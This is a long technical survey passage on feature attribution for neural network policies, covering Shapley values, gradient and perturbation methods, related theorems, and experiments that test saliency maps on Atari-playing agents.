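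Kumar and colleagues show that a Shapley value can mislead even with one feature. Let the output be $2 - (x-1)^2$, and let $x$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is at its maximum of 2, and the feature's Shapley value is also 2. Someone might wrongly conclude from this positive value that a higher $x$ would increase the output. An impossibility theorem extends this kind of limit to Integrated Gradients.

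Their objection about duplicated features matters most for stacked frames. Suppose each of the robot's two sensors detects an obstacle half the time, independently of the other, and an engineer adds a third input that repeats the distance sensor's reading. Under conditional averaging, the camera's share of the credit falls from a half to a third, although the robot brakes in the same situations. The paddle's score can therefore depend on whether we count the ball in four frames as one feature or four. Beechey and colleagues suggest computing Shapley values for groups of features, which also reduces the amount of computation. This solves the problem if there is an obvious way to form the groups, but the axioms don't specify how to form them.

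Overall averaging avoids giving credit to unused copies, but it exposes the scores to manipulation. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved fairly on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates. The Shapley values made these models look fair while still satisfying all four axioms, because the axioms apply to $u(S)$ even when it is misleading.

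Another criticism of Shapley values comes from comparing them with logical explanations, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose current values guarantee the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the Shapley formula counts groups of features that an explanation shouldn't consider.

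An invented example shows the source of the disagreement. A cleaning robot keeps working unless its battery is low and its charger is nearby. If the battery is full and the charger is nearby, the full battery guarantees that the robot keeps working, so the charger is irrelevant in the logical sense. If all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley values are 0.375 for the battery and −0.125 for the charger. The negative score comes from the group that contains only the charger, because learning that the charger is nearby, without knowing the battery level, lowers the probability of cleaning from 0.75 to 0.5. This is correct information about the probability, but it doesn't explain why this robot kept working. "Refutation" therefore seems too strong to me, though the result does show that a non-zero score doesn't prove a feature was needed.

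People tend to read too much into Shapley scores. Kumar and colleagues report that in one study many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP computes and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Specialists can make mistakes too. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues disclose that they had accidentally swapped the scores of two features in a 2023 example about a taxi, for which they had given a plausible explanation. They recommend treating any such explanation as a hypothesis to test. In Minesweeper, for example, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, and the behaviour scores confirmed this.

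### A controller for compressed air

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied SHAP to a policy that controls a tool factory's three air compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed. The policy sees the air pressure, up to five demand forecasts and each compressor's current level, and sets each compressor's output. Bezold and colleagues trained the policy in a simulation they built from about two weeks of factory measurements. On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

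One study compared three kinds of explanation for a policy that controls compressors: the average size of the gradient over 800 random states, SHAP values for 120 states against 1,024 background states, and sweeps of the demand forecast through its range at several fixed pressures. In the sweeps, the policy raised the compressors' output as demand rose and switched on more machines in steps. Gradients and SHAP both ranked pressure first in every trained version, usually followed by the nearest forecast. They disagreed in the version with three compressors and three forecasts, where SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast and the gradient didn't.

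The policy has so few inputs that the sweeps could show directly whether it responds sensibly to pressure and demand, and they are the best evidence in the study. The agreement between SHAP and gradients is weaker evidence, because no one knows the correct scores and both methods could miss the same thing. Physical plausibility doesn't test fidelity either. When the policy had trained for only five rounds, SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the pressure. Bezold and colleagues call this ranking incorrect, but a policy with so little training may really have depended on that input.

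The compressor levels may matter more than their low SHAP values suggest, because Bezold and colleagues added up the scores for all of the policy's outputs. If a compressor's level makes the policy raise one machine's output by 0.3 and lower another's by 0.3, the effects cancel and the level scores zero. Separate scores for each compressor would show whether this happened. The scores also explain the policy's settings, not the energy it used, so they can't show which inputs produced the 4 per cent saving. That would require outcome scores, which the simulation could have supplied.

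## Theorems that cover both families

For the compressor controller, SHAP and the gradient mostly agreed, although they come from different families. Several theorems show when methods from the two families must agree. These theorems weaken the claim that only gradient methods have a theoretical basis, because some scores belong to both families.

### A gradient computed from perturbations

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Stein's lemma gives the same average without differentiating the network. Take one feature $x$ and add normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The density of the noise and its slope are

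$$p(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad p'(\varepsilon) = -\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,p(\varepsilon)$$

Integration by parts moves the derivative from the network's output $f$ to the density, whose derivative we know:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f'(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \int f'(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = -\int f(x+\varepsilon)\,p'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

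The boundary term vanishes because the density falls to zero much faster than the output of a ReLU network can grow. The same argument works for each feature in turn, so for a whole observation

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The left side is SmoothGrad. The right side can be computed from the policy's outputs alone, by running the policy on noisy frames, multiplying each output by the noise that was added, averaging the products and dividing by the variance of the noise. For the agent with two shields and two coins, SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of one shield gave the shields a score of 0.48, and someone without access to the agent's weights could get the same score from its outputs.

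Agarwal and colleagues used the lemma to prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, their continuous variant of LIME, give the same scores if both use the same Gaussian noise and unlimited samples. C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at noisy copies of the input. When the noise is independent across features, the fitted weight of feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon),\,\varepsilon_i\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

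The noise has mean zero, so this covariance equals $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i f(x+\varepsilon)]$, and $w_i$ is the right side of Stein's identity. In tests on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features, about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to give nearly the same scores.

The equivalence also means the two methods share the stability limit described earlier. The limit's published constant is too small because the proof treats the total variation distance between two densities as the whole area between their curves, when it is half that area. To test stability, Agarwal and colleagues compared each input's scores with those of ten nearby inputs. The largest difference fell towards zero as the number of samples grew. Both methods converged with fewer samples when there was less noise, although less noise loosens the limit.

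The identity also means that the objection about off-distribution inputs applies to both methods if it applies to either, because SmoothGrad differentiates the network at the same static-covered frames on which the perturbation version runs it.

### Where the two versions differ

Methods that agree on average can need very different amounts of computation. Suppose a linear network has 28,224 inputs with weights of the same magnitude. A single backward pass gives every weight exactly. C-LIME also recovers them exactly, but needs 28,225 runs, one for each weight and one for the constant. Averaging output times noise would take about 2.8 million runs to reduce the error to 10 per cent of the weight. This figure assumes that $f(x)$ is subtracted from every output, which removes some scatter without changing the average, but still leaves a single sample's score for a pixel with a standard deviation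 about 168 times the pixel's weight.

The perturbation version works in a case where the gradient version fails. Suppose someone can see only the agent's actions, and records 1 if it goes left and 0 otherwise. This output is flat except for a jump at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and SmoothGrad is zero too. But with one feature, an input exactly on the boundary and noise of standard deviation 1, averaging output times noise gives a score of about 0.40 in size. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, and the version of Stein's lemma they use requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. This output meets both conditions, but the identity fails for it, so the theorem needs an output without jumps, such as a Q-value or a logit.

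A more general result comes from Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They consider attribution methods that are linear, and continuous in the sense that if one network's outputs approach another's everywhere, the scores do too. For continuous networks with inputs between 0 and 1, a classical theorem implies that every such score has the form

$$\phi_j(x,f) = \int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

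This is a weighted sum of the network's outputs at inputs $y$. The weights $\mu_{j,x}$ can be negative and don't depend on the network. Occlusion has a weight of $+1$ at the original input and $-1$ at the covered one. By Stein's identity, SmoothGrad is also a weighted sum of outputs, although its noise can move inputs outside the range from 0 to 1.

The plain gradient can't be computed by perturbation in this way, because a ripple too small to matter to the output can have any slope. Neither can Integrated Gradients when there are two or more features. Adding $0.001\sin\bigl(10{,}000(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$ to a network changes no output by more than 0.001, but along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ it adds 10 to the first feature's score and subtracts 10 from the second's. A linear score that can't be computed by perturbation in this way can therefore change greatly when the network's outputs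 barely change, so on this point the theory favours perturbation.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove a bound for any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and whose scores change at a limited rate as the network's outputs change. The scores can differ from the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline by at most an amount proportional to the number of features and to the network's greatest curvature. This constraint is weak for a deep policy, because there are 28,224 features and a ReLU network has folds, where the curvature has no limit. Smoothing the folds, as the paper suggests, makes the curvature finite, but it grows without limit as the smoothing is removed. The ripple example also shows that Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the condition on the rate of change.

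### Simple models that fit different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods from both families as ways of fitting a linear model $g$ to the network near the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\right]$$

The random variable $\xi$ determines the neighbourhood, meaning which altered inputs count and how often. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on them. The fitted weights are the importance scores.

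| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
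| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drops in output |

Matching slopes produces the familiar formulas because the vector with the smallest average squared distance from a set of vectors is their average. For SmoothGrad, those vectors are the gradients at the noisy inputs. For Integrated Gradients, the input is $tx$, and by the chain rule the slope with respect to the scaling of feature $i$ is $x_i\,\partial f(tx)/\partial x_i$. Averaging this slope over $t$ gives the Integrated Gradients score with a baseline of zero. Occlusion fits the scheme more loosely, because its linear model approximates the drop in output instead of the output.

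The scheme doesn't cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or LRP. It also excludes methods that discard the sign of their scores, since positive scores can't reproduce a linear model's negative weights. This rules out two of the best-known methods for Atari agents, the absolute gradients of Wang and colleagues and the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues, which squares the changes.

Han and colleagues compared seven of the methods on a small network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. The methods formed two groups with similar scores. One group contained SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. The other contained both gradient methods (Integrated Gradients and gradient times input) and perturbation methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion).

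For example, suppose a linear policy's preference for braking is $2x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, 2 and 10. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each feature's contribution relative to a zero baseline, which is 10 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The two groups of methods therefore rank the features in opposite order.

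### No free lunch, and how to choose

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any simple model in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve in approximating $f$. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. They prove this by taking the input where the explanation's error is largest and using the line segment from $x$ to that input as the second neighbourhood.

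The agent's shields contribute $3\min(x_1,1)$ to its preference for entering the room. Near two shields, a constant of 3 fits this contribution exactly, but at zero shields it is wrong by 3. Over the whole range from 0 to 2 shields, even the best linear explanation is wrong by 0.75 somewhere. The theorem is less discouraging than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. But it does show that asking for the best explanation makes sense only after choosing a neighbourhood.

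Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the network's weights when the network is linear. For continuous inputs, they therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods suits discrete inputs with more than two possible values, such as a number of shields, so they suggest designing a new method for these.

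There is good reason to distrust on/off methods when inputs are continuous. If the output is $\sin(\pi x)$, it is zero at both the input $x = 1$ and the baseline $x = 0$. Every method that evaluates only those two values gives the feature a score of zero, although the slope at the input is $-\pi$. A method that compares two points without evaluating any between them can miss any number of folds in a decision boundary.

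But whether a method should return the weights depends on the question. In the braking example, the contributions, 10 and 1, show what produced the current preference, while the weights show which input to adjust. For a policy that plays from pixels, the advice favors SmoothGrad because the inputs are nearly continuous. But removing an enemy is a better way to find out what the agent would do without it, because the enemy is either there or not.

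The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the output little if the ranking is right. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients and the on/off methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A method can therefore do better on a fidelity test merely because the test uses the same kind of perturbation as the method.

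### The best scores for chosen perturbations

If the neighbourhood has to be chosen anyway, one can choose it first and derive the scores from it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, do this with a measure called infidelity. Let $I$ be a random change that someone considers meaningful, so that the altered input is $x - I$. The infidelity of a list of scores $\Phi$ is

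$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\right]$$

The term $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Phi$ to zero gives the scores with the lowest infidelity:

$$\Phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[II^{\top}\right]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[I\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\right]$$

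This is ordinary least squares, and different choices of $I$ give methods from both families. If $I$ changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, $\Phi^*$ is the gradient. If it sets one feature at a time to zero, multiplying $\Phi^*$ by the input gives occlusion. With the Shapley weights, the same multiplication gives Shapley values. If $I$ is Gaussian noise, $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to Stein's identity and $\Phi^*$ is SmoothGrad.

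The robot that brakes if its camera or its distance sensor detects an obstacle shows how much the perturbations matter. Both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. If $I$ removes only one sensor at a time, the output never drops, and scores of zero are perfect. If $I$ always removes both, the output drops by 1, and any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect. Now suppose $I$ removes the camera, the distance sensor or both, each with probability one third:

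| Scores | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (occlusion) | 0.333 |
| ½ and ½ (Shapley values) | 0.167 |
| ⅓ and ⅓ (lowest infidelity) | 0.111 |

No scores reach zero infidelity here, because no sum of two fixed numbers can describe the effect of perturbing two redundant sensors. The lowest achievable infidelity therefore measures how much of the policy's behaviour under these perturbations any list of scores must miss, and most saliency maps come without such a measure.

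The formula can't be applied directly to Atari frames with black pixels if $I$ sets pixels to zero. A black pixel then never changes, so $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ has no inverse and the data don't determine that pixel's score. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse or adding a small amount to the diagonal. Either change makes the calculation possible but adds no evidence about the black pixels.

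For images, they propose removing whole squares of pixels, because the pixels around a scattered subset reveal most of its information. They report that the resulting explanations beat existing ones in their measurements and in experiments with people. The infidelity result is less impressive when the same squares are used for both fitting and testing, because $\Phi^*$ then has the lowest infidelity by construction.

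*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the mathematical content of perturbation methods lies in how they choose the changes to the input, how they combine the outputs and how users should interpret responses to unrealistic inputs. Yeh and colleagues' formula determines how to combine the outputs once someone has chosen the changes and accepted squared error. Choosing the changes and interpreting responses to unrealistic inputs remain matters of judgement.

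### When scores are no better than guessing

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that applies to both families. When the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour.

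One feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose the input is $x = 1$, the baseline is 0, and someone wants to know whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the policy's preference for an action. Compare two policies:

$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = x, \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = \tfrac{11}{9}\,x - \tfrac{20}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

Both preferences are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Both policies therefore get a score of 1, even though the slope at the input is 1 for the first preference and −1 for the second.

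Any rule that uses only the score must return "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both policies. It is then right about the first policy with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1-q$. Its average accuracy over the two policies is therefore $1/2$, the same as a coin flip.

The same trick works with many features. We can add to any policy a function $u$ of one feature that is zero near the feature's current value and equals $-s$ at its baseline. This doesn't change the policy's behaviour near the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness and the dummy axiom assign the whole effect of $u$ to that feature, and linearity adds it to the old score, which rises by $s$. Because $s$ can be any number, the score can take any value without any change in local behaviour.

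This argument requires that the class of models contain networks that agree near the input but differ elsewhere, and that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood where they agree. For SHAP with overall averaging, some of the background data must lie outside it instead. Deep policies with a black baseline seem to meet both conditions, so part of an Integrated Gradients score can come from the policy's output for a black screen, which the agent never needed to get right.

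In the one-feature example, occlusion also gives a score of 1 and fails in the same way. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the correct answer. The result here depends on how far the inputs that determine the score are from the input being explained, not on whether the method differentiates. The score of 1 is still the correct answer to a different question, which is how much the preference changed between the baseline and the input. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead on trained policies.

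### Limits on the policy instead of the method

A gradient is informative about nearby inputs only if the function's slope doesn't change too quickly. If the slope at a point is $s$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the slope keeps its sign within a distance of $|s|/L$. The rippled preference $x + 0.5\sin(10x)$ has a slope of 6 at zero and an $L$ of 50, so it is guaranteed to rise from zero to $x = 0.12$. It actually rises until about 0.18 and then falls.

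*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this dependence into a general test. The test starts with all the functions that could have produced the observed prediction and keeps those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. Gradients aren't informative if the function could be any differentiable one, but they become informative if its slopes and curvature are small enough. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. A developer can also make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds throughout a neighbourhood.

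This supports the part of the criticism about complex decision boundaries, but not the claim that perturbation methods are the weaker family. Günther and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Hill and colleagues that relates the uncertainty of explanations to the geometric complexity of the boundary. But the standard Günther and colleagues use is strict. An exact gradient gives true information about one frame even if it hardly reduces the complexity of the set of possible policies, and that information may be all someone needs to debug the frame.

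Correlated features cause a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry the same linear information. They checked the result in the proof language Lean. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders the features, not that scores add up to a total. Ranking a collinear pair is no better than chance. The car and its warning light are such a pair, because two policies that behave identically in training can rely on different inputs. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. This makes sense for describing what training tends to produce, but explaining one deployed policy requires knowing which input that policy uses.

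### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also have a positive result, which is that once the question is defined precisely, running the model repeatedly and checking the answer can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. Suppose the question is whether a Breakout agent would still move left if the ball were shifted by up to five pixels horizontally, vertically or both. This gives 11 × 11 = 121 positions. If the experimenter can edit the game state and render each one, 121 runs of the network are enough to answer the question, however complicated the decision boundary is.

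For a continuous feature, a limit on the steepness replaces a complete list. The rippled preference never changes by more than 6 per unit of distance. Dividing the interval into 60 equal parts and running the policy at the middle of each is enough to find the highest preference within a distance of 1, accurate to 0.1. Every point in the interval is then within 1/60 of a tested point, so the preference can't exceed the highest tested value by more than 0.1.

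Grids become impractical as features are added, because 60 values for each of four features already require about 13 million runs. Random queries scale better for estimating how common exceptions are. If the agent would choose a different action in 5 per cent of the neighbourhood, 59 random queries have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example, whatever the number of dimensions. But, like the stability rate, they will probably miss a very rare exception. Direct queries work best for questions about a few variables, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle.

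## Experiments on trained policies

To check a saliency map, researchers need a fact about the policy that they didn't get from the map. They can build the fact into the policy during training, edit the game and watch what the agent does, or alter the network and see whether the map changes.

### Planting a known answer

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent in each of three games to copy the moves of a strong "expert" agent. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame that encoded the expert's most probable action, so the new agent could play well by reading those pixels. They trained a control agent the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the rest of the frame. After 3 million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

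Blur maps clearly distinguished the two groups of agents in all three games. The control agents strengthen this result, because a method that marks any odd bright pixel would have marked the random hints too. But the test was easy, because a local blur nearly erases hints that are small, isolated and high in contrast. The agents also learned by imitation instead of from rewards, and the researchers judged the difference by eye. Scrambling the hints during play would have shown how much each agent relied on them, but the paper reports no such test.

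The maps also helped people with no training in the subject. Thirty-one students watched videos of the two Breakout agents, first without maps and then with them, and chose the agent with the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with real hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Seven more students chose the control agent after seeing the maps. Since everyone saw the plain videos first, some of the gain could come from watching the agents twice. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 didn't give the right answer.

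In the same paper, Greydanus and colleagues interpret maps of ordinary agents, where nobody knew in advance what the agent relied on. One Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. Its map was bright on its own paddle and nearly dark on the ball, and the researchers concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. But the blur changes only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could work out the ball's position from earlier frames. The ball would then get a low score even if the agent relied on it, as either of the braking robot's two sensors would.

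A finding about Ms. Pac-Man is more convincing. The maps suggested that weak agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards. They found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, which anyone can confirm without a saliency map, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

### Testing what people read into the maps

The Pong explanation is one of 46 published claims that Atrey and colleagues collected in 2019. Of these, 21 relied on gradient maps, 11 on perturbation maps, 5 on object maps and 9 on attention mechanisms built into the network. Only three claims had further experimental support, two of them based on object maps and none on gradient maps. For one of the object-map claims, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it. Other claims are hard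 to test, such as one that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and used versions of the games whose internal state they could edit. For each test they made gradient, blur and object maps of the same states.

**The Breakout tunnel.** The agent's map was bright at a gap in the brick wall, which suggested that it had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel dimmed as it moved left and brightened as it moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle left as well nor reflecting the scene restored the original pattern. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location.

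This result undermines the explanation but doesn't show that the map was wrong. Nothing in training forces a network to respond equally to the left and right of the screen, so this policy may have responded more strongly to tunnels in some places. The map would then be faithful, and the mistake would be to call the learned pattern "tunnels". Testing the aiming would also require recording where the agent sends the ball in each version of the scene.

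In the maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers edited the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of up to 1,000 time steps each. All four edits changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness in the object maps changed over time in nearly the same way as in ordinary play.

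The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was weak for every kind of map. It ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. For gradient maps it was 0.281 with random scores, 0.286 with a frozen score and 0.261 with the countdown. The strongest correlation accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation.

The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but in its table all are significant except the one for the frozen score, which has a correlation of 0.041 and a p-value above 0.05. The p-values are calculated as if 1,000 consecutive time steps were independent observations, so they exaggerate the significance. The procedure may also have created some of the correlation. After an agent died, the researchers held its reward at the last value and set the brightness to zero, so an early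 death changed both.

The maps correctly marked the score as something the policy depended on, since editing the score changed the agent's behaviour. But the brightness was similar whether an edit harmed the agent a little or a lot, and it didn't show what the agent used the score for.

**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers measured the correlation between brightness and distance for each of five enemies, first in 1,000 frames of ordinary play and then after moving the enemies. A negative correlation means closer enemies were brighter.

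| Map | Ordinary play | Enemies moved |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

(The first range leaves out an entry of −0.298, whose p-value of 0.35 fits only a correlation of −0.0298, so it is probably a misprint.)

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness in blur or gradient maps, but this claim is too strong. During ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter in the blur maps when they were close. When the researchers set the distances themselves, the link was no longer significant for four of the five, so something else, such as the stage of the game, may have affected both distance and brightness. The gradient results for moved enemies are hard to interpret because the table gives a slope, a correlation and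 a p-value of exactly zero for every enemy. This suggests that the recorded scores never varied or that the calculation failed.

These experiments give no reason to prefer gradient maps. Brightness in the gradient maps was about as weakly related to the agent's reward as brightness in the object maps, and it was no better at indicating whether the agent was attending to nearby enemies.

### Randomising the weights

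Huber and colleagues object that tests of this kind can't distinguish a faulty map from a person's misreading of a good one. In 2022 they published a benchmark that needs no human interpretation. They trained a DQN for each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout) and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game: occlusion, blurring, RISE, LIME and SARFA.

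Huber and colleagues first tested whether a map depends on what the network learned, using a method that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. The method replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and makes a new map after each step. A faithful map should change a lot. If it hardly changes, it probably shows properties of the picture, such as its edges. Huber and colleagues measured how similar the maps were by comparing the order of the pixels' scores, local structure and the directions of edges.

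Most of the methods passed, and did about as well as the best gradient methods had in earlier tests on image classifiers. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues were the main exception, because they changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the network's internal features into Q-values, so a map that barely depends on it can't show much about the choice of action.

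The fault was in the score. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights, while replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Huber and colleagues think the original formula measures a general disturbance of the outputs because it includes every action.

A short calculation supports this. Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, so that the Q-values are $Wh + b$. If a blur changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, its score is

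$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$$

Now replace $W$ with independent random weights that have mean zero and variance $s^2$. With $n$ actions, the average score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n s^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

This depends only on how far the blur moved the hidden layer, so a random output layer still produces a sensible-looking map of where the network is sensitive, even though its Q-values are meaningless. The change in a single action's Q-value is $w_a\cdot\Delta h$, where $w_a$ is that action's row of $W$, so it depends on the direction of the learned weights.

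LIME failed only the comparison of edges, probably because all its maps of a given frame use the same superpixels and so have the same borders, whatever the weights are.

Passing the test is not evidence that a map ranks the pixels correctly. If we reversed the ranking in a faithful map, so that the least important pixel got the highest score, the new map would depend on the weights just as much.

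### Uncovering a frame step by step

The benchmark's second test, the insertion test, does check the ranking. Huber and colleagues adapted it from *RISE*. It starts from a completely covered frame and uncovers the pixels in order of their scores, highest first. At each step it uncovers 84 of the 7,056 pixel positions and runs the network again. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output should rise early, so the result is the area under the curve of outputs.

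The researchers had to choose a fill and an output, and they tried two of each. The fill was either black or random noise. One output was the Q-value of the action, divided by its value for the original frame so that every curve ends at 1. The other was an estimate of the advantage:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

Here $I$ is the frame and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The formula subtracts the average Q-value instead of the state value, but either subtraction removes anything that affects all actions equally. The Q-value results show how well a map highlights what matters to the agent's estimate of its situation, and the advantage results show the same for the agent's choice of action.

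The results for Ms. Pac-Man depended strongly on the fill. Higher is better, and the last row is for maps made of random numbers:

| Map | Q-value, black test | Q-value, noise test | Advantage, black test | Advantage, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
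| Greydanus blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the test covered pixels with black, black occlusion scored 3.08, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used noise instead, black occlusion scored only 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Grey occlusion showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because mid-grey is the average of the noise. These differences are large compared with the sampling error, which would be about 0.1 or less if the 1,000 states were independent. The error may be larger because states from a stream of play resemble each other.

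SARFA with blurring did well only in the noise test, although blurring is meant to avoid having to choose a colour. RISE's scores varied least between the two fills and beat those of the random maps in all four columns, but they were far below the best in each.

The best method also depended on the output. Occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, as one would expect from their formulas. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often marked the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did. Huber and colleagues take this as a sign that SARFA isolates the choice of action, because the rules don't require a player to know the score. But a policy may use the score anyway, and the Amidar agent did worse when its score display changed.

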